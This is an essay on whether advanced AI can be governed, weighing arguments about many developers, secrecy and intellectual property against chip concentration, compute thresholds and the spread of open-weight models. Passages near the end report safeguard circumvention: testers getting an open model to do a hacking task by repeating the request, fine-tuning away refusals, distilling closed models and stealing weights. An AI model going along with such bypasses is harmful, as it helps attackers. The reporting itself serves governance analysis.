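# Is advanced AI ungovernable? Many actors, secrecy, intellectual property and the powers governments hold

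## The claim that AI cannot be governed

AI governance means the laws, official orders, technical standards and agreements that constrain how people develop and use artificial intelligence. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Baker (2021) reported that some commentators consider AI "ungovernable". In their view, AI covers many fields and capabilities, and a wide range of companies and academic groups develop it, many of them in secret to protect intellectual property and profits. Baker answered that "it is an overstatement to call AI ungovernable".

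The claim that AI is ungovernable means that no realistic set of rules could reliably constrain how people develop and use it. Someone can think that governments now govern AI badly without believing this. The case for the claim has four premises: the breadth of the technology, the number and variety of the people building it, their secrecy, and their intellectual property. The last two are easy to confuse, but intellectual property is a reason for secrecy, because it gives developers legal and commercial grounds to keep outsiders from seeing their work. Baker names none of the commentators who make the claim, and his answer covers only the development of AI for national security, which is probably narrower than what they had in mind.

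### What there is to govern

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train a model instead of writing its behavior line by line. They set up a mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable values, feed data through it, and have a computer change the values slightly after each error until the outputs improve. The resulting values are the model's weights. They are stored in an ordinary computer file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

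Training an AI model and using it to answer questions both require computing power, or compute. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Training a leading model takes vastly more of these operations than answering one question does. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest existing level of capability.

A developer that lets the public use a model can keep the weights on its own servers, where users send requests and get back only the answers. The developer can then log requests, refuse some of them, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, but it then cannot recall the copies. Openness can also be partial. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) break AI into its components and show that each has its own degree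 of openness, so a company may publish its methods but keep its weights private.

Baker lists the inputs to AI development as hardware, data, talent, algorithms and computational capacity. Governments can control some of these much more easily than others. For example, officials can stop a shipment of chips at a port, but nobody can recall an algorithm that researchers around the world have already read.

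### Who has argued it

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by the attorney Matthew Scherer (2016), gives the fullest early version of the case. It describes four features of AI research that make it hard to regulate in advance. The research is discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure. It is diffuse, because the people working on one component may live far apart. It is discrete, meaning that different people can design separate components at different times and places without coordinating. It is opaque, because outsiders may be unable to learn how a finished system works or to reverse-engineer it.

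Scherer contrasted AI with the dangerous technologies of the twentieth century. Nuclear plants and chemical works were expensive and conspicuous, and their staff had to be on site, so regulators could easily find out who was creating a risk and where. For AI, he pointed to scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 changes to it, and on a single day that month the contributors included people in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. A developer who later builds the library into a product may have no contract with any of them. He illustrated opacity by comparing software with cars. Mechanics and parts makers understand how a car's roughly 30,000 parts fit together, but the code in bought-in software is often proprietary. He added that firms could move AI work abroad if rules at home became too intrusive.

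Scherer concluded that effective regulation should still be possible. The most important AI need not come from a dorm room, even though people can develop AI in one. Large companies were already buying up the field (Google had paid $500 million for the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014), and he expected the main advances to come from highly visible firms that regulators and courts could easily identify, especially if computing power turned out to be crucial. Computing power did turn out to be crucial, and discreetness, the feature he called the most jarring, describes the leading developers of 2026 much less well than it described contributors to scikit-learn.

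Seven years later, Bremmer, a political scientist, and Suleyman, the head of an AI company, gave a bleaker account in *The AI power paradox* (2023). They observed that a handful of companies controlled what AI models could do and who could use them, and that these companies "jealously guard their computing power and algorithms". Even if smaller developers later overtook these companies, they argued, the technology would still develop outside government. They also stressed how cheaply people can copy a model. Governments might control the chips that training requires, but a finished model needs far fewer chips to run, so control over training does little to stop its spread. They argued that a single "breakout" model could do untold damage, so governance must be "watertight everywhere". In *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), a shorter version published that December, they warned that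 one defection could let a dangerous model escape.

They too proposed ways to govern AI: a scientific panel modeled on the one for climate change, an arrangement between the United States and China that would borrow verification methods from arms control, and a board that would respond to AI emergencies the way financial authorities respond to banking crises.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a later paper from the London institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that the political economy of AI makes binding international coordination "close to impossible". Its case rests mainly on incentives. The United States prefers to shield its industry, China cannot accept inspections that would give third parties access to confidential weights and training processes, and countries without frontier developers mostly want access to the technology. Private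 secrecy adds to the difficulty, because companies treat training data, model designs and safety test results as proprietary, and agencies lack the staff and computers to check what companies tell them. The paper compares the €1 billion allotted to implementing and enforcing the European Union's AI Act with an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 alone.

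This argument has two limits. It concerns agreements between states, and Wilkinson and colleagues say that the United States could regulate its own companies if it chose. They also do not think the deadlock is permanent. Their paper is largely a plan for using a crisis to break it, as happened when the Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety norms and the 2008 crash led to banking rules. The obstacle they describe is mostly governments' unwillingness to act, and partly their lack of information. Lack of legal power plays a smaller part, though they do say that governments have no authority to compel disclosure. Baker disagrees on that point, at least for the United States, because he reads the Defense Production Act as already allowing the president to demand information from AI companies.

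*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, makes the sharpest recent case that too many actors are developing AI for governments to control it. Steven Koonin, a former under secretary in the US Department of Energy, thinks governments can regulate the use of AI within their countries, and already do, but cannot control the development of ever more capable systems. He writes that dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions are developing AI, that the methods are published, and that any determined actor with a credit card and a cloud account can rent the compute. He argues that inspectors would have nothing distinctive to look for, that states would defect from any burdensome agreement, and that the benefits of AI in medicine, farming and education would weaken political support for restraint.

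That last remark is true of a capable model but misleading about a frontier one. Chatham House cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a single future training run could require $100 billion in capital. Koonin's conclusion is also milder than his premises. He says the obstacles do not make governance impossible, and he recommends that frontier developers in the United States keep records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a designated government body to see.

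So none of the writers who develop Baker's premises most carefully reaches the conclusion he reports. Of those who do say that regulation will fail, Carne Ross, in *How Power Works*, comes closest to the commentators Baker had in mind. Ross argues that neither government regulation nor self-regulation will work, partly because AI "is often concealed". But he also relies on the idea that AI forms a complex system, and that such systems resist regulation whoever builds them.

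Most of the other flat denials rest on different grounds. The Washington Examiner's *Becoming ungovernable* (2023), reprinted from a blog of the American Enterprise Institute, doubts that AI regulation is feasible at all because regulators are "boundedly rational". They cannot foresee everything AI will do and lack the resources to guard against every risk they do foresee, so they must choose among risks, and politicians may choose whatever protects their own position. Depp, a lawyer at the Committee for Justice, gives a plain "no" to the question of whether government can regulate AI effectively. His essay, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, blames regulators' lack of knowledge and the tendency of limited oversight to grow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* (2025) also starts from regulators' lack of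 knowledge but reaches a more modest conclusion, that they sometimes do too much and sometimes too little.

*Why Regulating AI Will be Difficult*, from TRAILS, a research institute at the University of Maryland, cites conflicts with free-speech law as well as logistical problems. In *Nobody's Decision*, Heidelberg (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that people developed AI to perfect administrative control, and that any attempt to control AI will therefore depend on AI.

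These objections deserve separate answers. They would apply equally to a technology that one company built in public, so evidence about the number of developers or about trade secrets is not relevant to them.

### From "hard to reach everyone" to "cannot be governed"

Written out as an argument, the claim Baker reports runs as follows.

1. AI spans many fields, so no single agency or rule fits all of it.
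2. Many companies, universities and individuals, in many countries, develop it.
3. Many of them work in secret.
4. Intellectual property gives them reasons, and perhaps legal means, to resist disclosure.
5. Therefore no government can find, reach and inspect everyone who develops AI.
6. Therefore AI cannot be governed.

The first four lines make the fifth quite plausible. The sixth follows from it only if rules that miss some developers fail to constrain AI, a premise the short version leaves out. People don't assume this in most areas of law. Tax and drug laws, for example, fail to catch many violators but still change what most people do.

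Bremmer and Suleyman are unusual in stating the missing premise, that AI governance must cover every country and company to work, and in giving a reason for it. They point out that each country's cuts in greenhouse gases add up, so a country that stays out weakens the result without destroying it. AI safety, in their view, depends on the worst-governed country or company. If one escaped model can cause a catastrophe, rules that cover 99 developers out of 100 may do little good.

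Rules that cover only some AI developers can remove most of the risk, even where a single failure is enough for disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 developers lie outside the rules and that each independently has a 1 percent chance of releasing a catastrophic model. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If governments bring 95 of the 100 under rules that work, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 percent. Partial coverage removes little of the risk when the developers left outside are very numerous or very likely to fail. Developers also differ in how dangerous they are. If the greatest risks come from the most capable models, covering the few companies able to build them reduces the risk by more than their number suggests, at least until others catch up.

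The second and third premises are also in tension. Koonin thinks AI is hard to control because its methods are public and anyone can use them, while Baker's commentators think so because developers hide their work. They can both be right, but about different people. Regulators can easily see the thousands of people who work with published code and open-weight models, but have trouble reaching them. They know where to find the few companies with the largest computers, but not what those companies' next models can do. Combining the two difficulties describes a developer who is both unreachable and invisible, which may not be true of those building frontier models.

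### What would count as success

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what governing AI would have to achieve. Bremmer and Suleyman set the strictest standard, "watertight" control over every developer. AI may well be ungovernable by that standard. Koonin's three obstacles matter most here, because his argument is about comprehensive control of development worldwide.

A second standard requires control over frontier developers only. Scherer's expectation about large, visible firms amounts to this standard, and several recent proposals and laws adopt it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses registration regimes for frontier models, and Koonin notes that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act impose transparency and safety duties on the companies that develop them. A government could meet this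 standard while thousands of smaller projects went on without its knowledge. The value of meeting it depends on how soon those projects can match today's frontier models.

The third standard is whether society can limit the harm from AI, even without controlling its development. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk. Their later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls attempts to stop the spread of AI brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that controlling them constrains everyone downstream. Defenses spread across society have no single point of failure. Koonin's proposals to harden critical infrastructure and screen orders for synthetic DNA also fit this standard,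 as does Scherer's plan to limit the legal liability of developers who submit to certification and hold the rest strictly liable for the harm their systems cause.

These measures do not require a government to find every model, but they assume that people will survive the first failures and can learn from them. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that no one can assume this, because the damage AI might do "has no obvious cap". Scherer similarly concedes that liability offers little protection against a catastrophe, because it applies only after harm has occurred. The argument for controlling development itself therefore becomes stronger as the worst possible outcome gets worse.

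In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock judge that regulating AI effectively will be "unusually difficult" even compared with earlier emerging technologies, which have been regulated with mixed success. One can accept that all three standards will be this hard to meet and still think that only the first is impossible.

### Baker's replies

Baker gives three replies to commentators who claim AI cannot be governed. First, existing statutes already give agencies and elected officials tools for regulating AI where national security is at stake. Second, executive orders and the president's constitutional powers supply more. Third, people once called nonproliferation, the effort to limit the spread of nuclear and other weapons, ungovernable too because it involves many actors, yet governments built a working system by being "purposeful" about it. The first two replies show that a government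 has the legal power to act, but not that it knows enough to act well. The third is reassuring only if governments are purposeful about AI too. Baker partly concedes this when he urges policymakers to learn what their tools are, examine the shortcomings and fix them before an emergency.

His first two replies also differ in how long their effects last. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds companies and individuals directly and stays in force until the legislature repeals it or it expires. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It creates no new power over private companies, so the president must already have that power under the Constitution or a statute. Mark and Scher (2025) state the same rule for agencies that would regulate AI: "Authority Must Flow From Congress". Baker's example includes both a statute and an executive order.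 The Defense Production Act is a statute, and Executive Order 13603, which President Obama issued in 2012, delegates the president's powers under one part of the act to six cabinet secretaries.

A president can rescind a predecessor's executive orders. President Biden's 2023 order directed federal agencies to develop standards for governing AI, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Koonin traces what followed. An order of December 2025 sought to override state AI laws, and in March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a uniform national standard, which would need a statute to last. An order of June 2026 then set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators, and specified that its text does not authorize mandatory licensing.

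## How many actors and fields a government must reach

Legal power over AI developers is useful only if a government can find them, and the premise of breadth holds that there are too many to find. A government can apply rules at any layer of the industry, and the number of actors it would have to reach depends on the layer. One company makes the machines that print advanced chips. A few others design the chips, manufacture them or rent them out. Developers train models on the rented chips, and the models have about a billion users, including businesses and individuals.

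### Machines, factories and chip designs

Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes (Hsiao, *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, 2026). In July 2026 ASML's executives said they were preparing to raise output of its most important machines by about 30 percent in each of the next two years, or nearly 70 percent in total. By October the company was warning that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up*, 2026). Replacing ASML would be very hard, partly because it depends on 5,100 suppliers (ASML, *2025 Annual Report*).

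The Dutch government can therefore control worldwide sales of new EUV machines by regulating one firm. Older equipment is much more widespread. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that China bought 33 percent of the tools ASML sold in 2025, counted by unit, for factories that make older chips, and that some of these machines are reportedly getting grey-market upgrades.

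The next layer consists of companies that make chips designed by others. Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5 percent of this market's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 percent for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4 percent for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). The ten largest manufacturers together took 96.5 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

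Those figures include cheap chips for televisions and laptops, so they understate how few companies can make chips for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity at about 90 percent. Nearly all high-end AI chips also go through a TSMC packaging process that joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's lead may shrink. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) points out that Intel and Samsung both brought chips from the newest generation of factories to market before TSMC did. But even if both win large orders for AI chips, governments will have only three manufacturers to deal with at this layer.

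Chip design is less concentrated. Epoch AI tracks six designers of leading AI chips, four in the United States (Amazon, AMD, Google and Nvidia) and two in China (Cambricon and Huawei). Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia about 65.5 percent of the computing power that the largest suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and its figures imply about 22 percent for Google and 3 percent for Huawei. Peddie, in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, counts 108 companies with AI processors but gives a single firm 95 percent of the market. The two shares probably differ because Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centers, which a count of sales can miss. On either measure, one company has most of the market, so the number of companies is a poor guide to who supplies the chips.

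A chip designer can tell a government where large orders went. Nvidia's four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI. But a designer may not know what its customers run on the chips, so a government that wants to know about training has to ask the companies that run the data centers.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Researchers compare stocks of different chips by converting them into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about a quarter and all Chinese companies together held just over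 5 percent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

AI developers often don't own the computing clusters they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A government could require cloud companies to verify who rents very large clusters, report those customers and cut off any who break the rules. This would work less well for Google DeepMind and Meta, which run most of their work on chips owned by Google and Meta themselves. They have no independent supplier to regulate, so a government would have to put the duty on the developers.

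Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of the leading developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The ranking at the top is uncertain because DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The cost of keeping up has risen sharply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

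Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five developers still use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, to running open-weight models and to systems such as those that choose posts for an Instagram feed. A government that tracked every AI chip would therefore spend much of its effort on activity it has no reason to stop. Computing power may become more concentrated, however. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's supply and their stock grows a third faster than the world's total each year, they will hold about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, and such growth would soon run into limits on chip production and capital.

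### What it takes to train a large model

Koonin's claim that any determined actor with a credit card can rent the necessary compute is easy to check with arithmetic. Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that the Biden administration used in its rules for AI. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, but it loses time waiting for data and for other chips, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10^14. The calculation is then:

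- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million.
- Ninety days contain 2,160 hours, so finishing in that time takes about 32,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which would raise the $2 price to $2.60 and the total to about $181 million. Newer chips would reduce the number needed. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so about 14,000 of them could do the same work if they ran equally efficiently. They would lower the total only if they also cost less per operation. The table applies the same assumptions to runs one-tenth and ten times the size.

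| Training compute | H100s for a 90-day run | TPUv7s for a 90-day run | Cost at $2.60 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 1,400 | $18 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 14,000 | $181 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 140,000 | $1.8 billion |

These sums cover one successful run and exclude staff, data and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other research used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A newcomer would therefore have to spend much more than the table suggests to reach the same point.

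A training run of 10^26 FLOP is too large to buy with a credit card, but it is no longer limited to the five leading companies. It would occupy less than 2 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned 5 percent of world supply, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is enough for about 30 such runs at once. Compute is a chokepoint because so few companies supply new chips, but controlling most of the chips does not give a government control over all large training runs, because a small share is enough for several.

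The size of frontier AI projects makes them hard to hide. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that countries can probably see a good deal of each other's projects as long as training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they add that this could change. It would change if developers learned to reach the same abilities with far fewer chips, so a government that relies on compute has to keep checking what abilities a given amount of it can produce.

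### Selecting developers by a compute threshold

A compute threshold turns these costs into a legal test by placing extra duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as one test for general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models above that level, developed by twelve companies and no universities. Nine companies were outside China (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection and Aramco) and three were Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, now Z.ai).

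That count is rough. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, and where developers published too little, it inferred training compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator would need developers to report their training compute.

The number of models above compute thresholds is rising quickly because training runs are growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models for release, and divided that amount between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027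 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecasts broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on Epoch AI's database.

A well-staffed agency could handle a few hundred models, especially as one company often makes several. The main difficulty is that a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover more than the most capable models. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $18 million by the calculation above, which many companies could afford, and the price keeps falling. Duties written for the largest developers would then also fall on smaller ones that may not have the staff to meet them.

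Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. This keeps the workload steady, but training compute for leading models has grown four to five times a year, so a record-setting model would drop below the threshold after about a year and a half. It would be no less dangerous than when the rules first covered it. A moving threshold makes sense if society adapts to each level of capability within that time, but a fixed one makes more sense if certain abilities stay dangerous however common they become.

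Both kinds leave most developers out. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold, and considered only 156 of them notable. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later versions as one. Kumar and Manning warn that the number of regulated models could be higher than they forecast if the law also covers companies that modify someone else's model.

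### Universities and users

Universities no longer train the largest models, though they are central to the claim that AI has too many developers to govern. A single training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost far more than an ordinary research grant. Good figures on universities' own computers are scarce, but Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) provides indirect evidence by counting mentions of chips in open research papers. Mentions of Apple chips, which researchers mostly use in ordinary Macs, rose from 741 in 2025 to 998 in 2026, while mentions of AMD chips rose from 251 to 472. Companies also write many of these papers, so the counts show that much open research runs on modest machines, but they don't measure the gap in computing power between universities and companies.

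Universities contribute ideas and people. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current wave of AI, on two graphics cards made for video games. Google hired all three the following year, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. In 2023 researchers at Stanford published a simpler way to train models on people's preferences between answers, and Meta used it for its Llama 3 models. No plausible compute threshold would have covered either project. Governments can attach conditions to research funding, but they would have little reason to license work of this kind. If the results matter for safety, it will be when a company applies them at scale, and that company will be easy to identify.

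Users are the only group too numerous to supervise individually. OpenAI alone serves about a billion people, and 88 percent of organizations had adopted AI by 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*. Governments can still punish a user who commits fraud with a chatbot, as they punish other fraud. They can also reach users through the companies that run the models, unless those users run open-weight models themselves.

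### Regulating uses, models or companies

The claim that AI covers too many fields is separate from the claim that it has too many developers. Even if a single company built all AI, a government would have to decide what its law covered and which agency enforced it. A hospital, a bank and an army may all use the same model, and a medical regulator lacks the expertise to oversee military uses.

Lawmakers also have no settled term for what they want to regulate. *Advanced AI governance*, a review of research in the field, lists a dozen names for advanced AI, among them "artificial general intelligence", "general-purpose AI system" and "highly capable foundation models". These terms have different meanings. A law about systems that match human abilities would need a test of human-level ability, and it would leave out the much weaker systems that a law about general-purpose systems would cover.

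A compute threshold avoids that argument because officials can measure compute, but it covers some fields and misses others. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, it found mostly language models and a few video generators. It found no image generators and no models for biology, audio or game-playing. A law with that threshold would therefore miss a program that forges photographs or designs proteins, however harmful it might be. This gap is acceptable in a law about the risks of general-purpose models, as long as other laws cover the rest.

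A government can instead regulate what people do with AI. Each agency then handles the field it already understands, and nobody needs to define AI very precisely, because the law concerns the medical diagnosis or the loan decision. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that such rules have a place but argues that they can easily become onerous. Even good ones, in his view, are insufficient for the most advanced systems, partly because some precautions must come before any use. For example, only the developer can check training data for security flaws or make a model hard to trick into ignoring its safeguards.

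Rules for models put the duties on the developer, but Ball thinks "the model" is becoming a poor legal category. Developers now update models almost weekly. Many thresholds also failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from extra training on top of an existing model. If future models learn continuously, regulators will have no finished version to approve.

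Ball would regulate companies instead. The rules would cover all of a company's models, including those it uses only internally, along with its research practices and security. This would deal with the weekly updates and cover dangerous work that never becomes a product. The rules would still need a threshold for which companies they cover. It could be based on spending or total computing power, both of which are harder to disguise than the size of a single training run. But corporate boundaries also change. SpaceX has acquired xAI and has since agreed to rent one of its largest data centers to Anthropic, so a list based on who owns the chips would soon be wrong.

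### Can only the frontier be governed?

Ball goes further and argues that, for now, governments should aim to govern only the frontier. He thinks a general system of AI governance is unlikely to be possible at present, because the ability to build capable AI spreads quickly to smaller developers whom the state cannot easily observe, and because the uses of AI are too varied for a single regime. Frontier companies are few, so governments can follow what they do without a huge increase in staff. New abilities are also likely to appear at these companies first, so officials can see what many others will soon have. Smaller companies may also copy the leaders' standards. Ball expects only "a modicum of order", not absolute control.

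Under Ball's proposal, government would authorize several competing private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. One can accept his argument for governing at the frontier and still prefer mandatory rules.

The figures in this section support his factual claim. Five companies lead in computing power, and by mid-2025 a dozen had trained a model using more than 10^25 FLOP. One agency could manage that many companies, but they don't all fall under one government's authority. The US government can regulate the five leaders directly, but it has no such authority over Z.ai or Huawei and can only try to limit what they buy.

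The main objection is that models below the frontier can also cause serious harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Rules for American frontier companies could delay the first dangerous hacking model, but they would not stop a similar one from becoming available to anyone within the year. Ball concedes part of this, noting that people who hold a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with very little compute, and that the balance between the benefits and risks of open models could change.

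His best reply is that the preview has value even if the ability later spreads. Six months may be enough to fix the most important software before attackers have the same tools. It is probably not enough to prepare for a biological threat, because defenses such as vaccines take longer to develop and distribute. So the value of governing only the frontier depends on how quickly the rest of society can prepare for each danger.

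Other harms don't require an advanced model. An employer can discriminate with a simple scoring program, and a fraudster can forge a photograph with an image generator that used less than a thousandth of the compute of a frontier model. Ball's inference that general governance is infeasible is weaker for these harms. He is right that a state cannot monitor every small developer, but it can enforce laws against discrimination and fraud without doing so. It needs to find the harm and the person responsible, and victims often report both. The state needs to know the developer in advance only if it is trying to prevent the harm.

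## How capabilities spread after a model is published or copied

A new capability stays exclusive to one frontier company only for a while. Others can then get it by downloading a comparable open-weight model, training a model on the answers of the company's model (distillation), stealing the weights, or waiting until they can afford to train their own. These routes take from months to years, and governments can block some much more easily than others.

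### Published weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays only to run it, not to train it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives running costs for models attacking a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

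A published model also has few safeguards beyond its training to refuse harmful requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that people can get around that training with clever prompts or with fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. When V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply just by repeating the request a few times. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison.

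The resulting risk is already practical. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

Researchers measure the lag between open and closed models by finding the earlier closed model that a new open one matches and comparing their release dates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used this method with 17 tests, eight of which have private questions. The table shows its results alongside those of the two government institutes and Epoch AI.

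| Source | What the tests covered | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, private questions | 8–10 months |
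| AISI, models from early to late 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train toward public questions, deliberately or not. The trend is unclear, since AISI found the gap in hacking ability narrowing, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap in general ability as widening slightly. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI compares the average gap in 2026 to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. All of these figures compare released models, so they understate how far open models are behind the leading companies' unreleased ones.

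The strongest open-weight models still need expensive servers. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. For a question *x*, the teacher gives each possible answer *y* a probability p_T(y|x), and the student gives it p_S(y|x). With full access to the teacher, a developer adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity, summed over all answers, as small as possible:

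L = −Σ p_T(y|x) · log p_S(y|x)

It is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the answers, not the probabilities, but can still ask a very large number of questions and train the student to assign high probability to the teacher's answers. This approximates the same result.

Training one model on another's outputs can be very cheap when the student model is already decent. In 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to turn a small Meta model into a passable assistant, using 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft's Phi models, which Microsoft trained partly on textbook-style questions from GPT-3.5. They matched or beat models about twice their size on standard tests.

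Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of distillation, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. It is hard to tell how much distillation has contributed to the progress of Chinese models, because their developers also have large computers and skilled researchers. American training data may also be helping them. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that US firms build training data that is then offered for sale to Chinese laboratories.

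Distillation is easier to obstruct than copying published weights, because the student's developer needs continuing access to the teacher. The teacher's owner can verify customers, hide the model's intermediate reasoning and look for accounts that send queries in bulk. It can also keep its best model for internal use, so that outsiders have no answers from it to train on.

### Theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can use them as fully as if they had been published, and other people may not know about the theft. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. A company can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, the transfer would take about 93 days, which gives the company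 much longer to notice.

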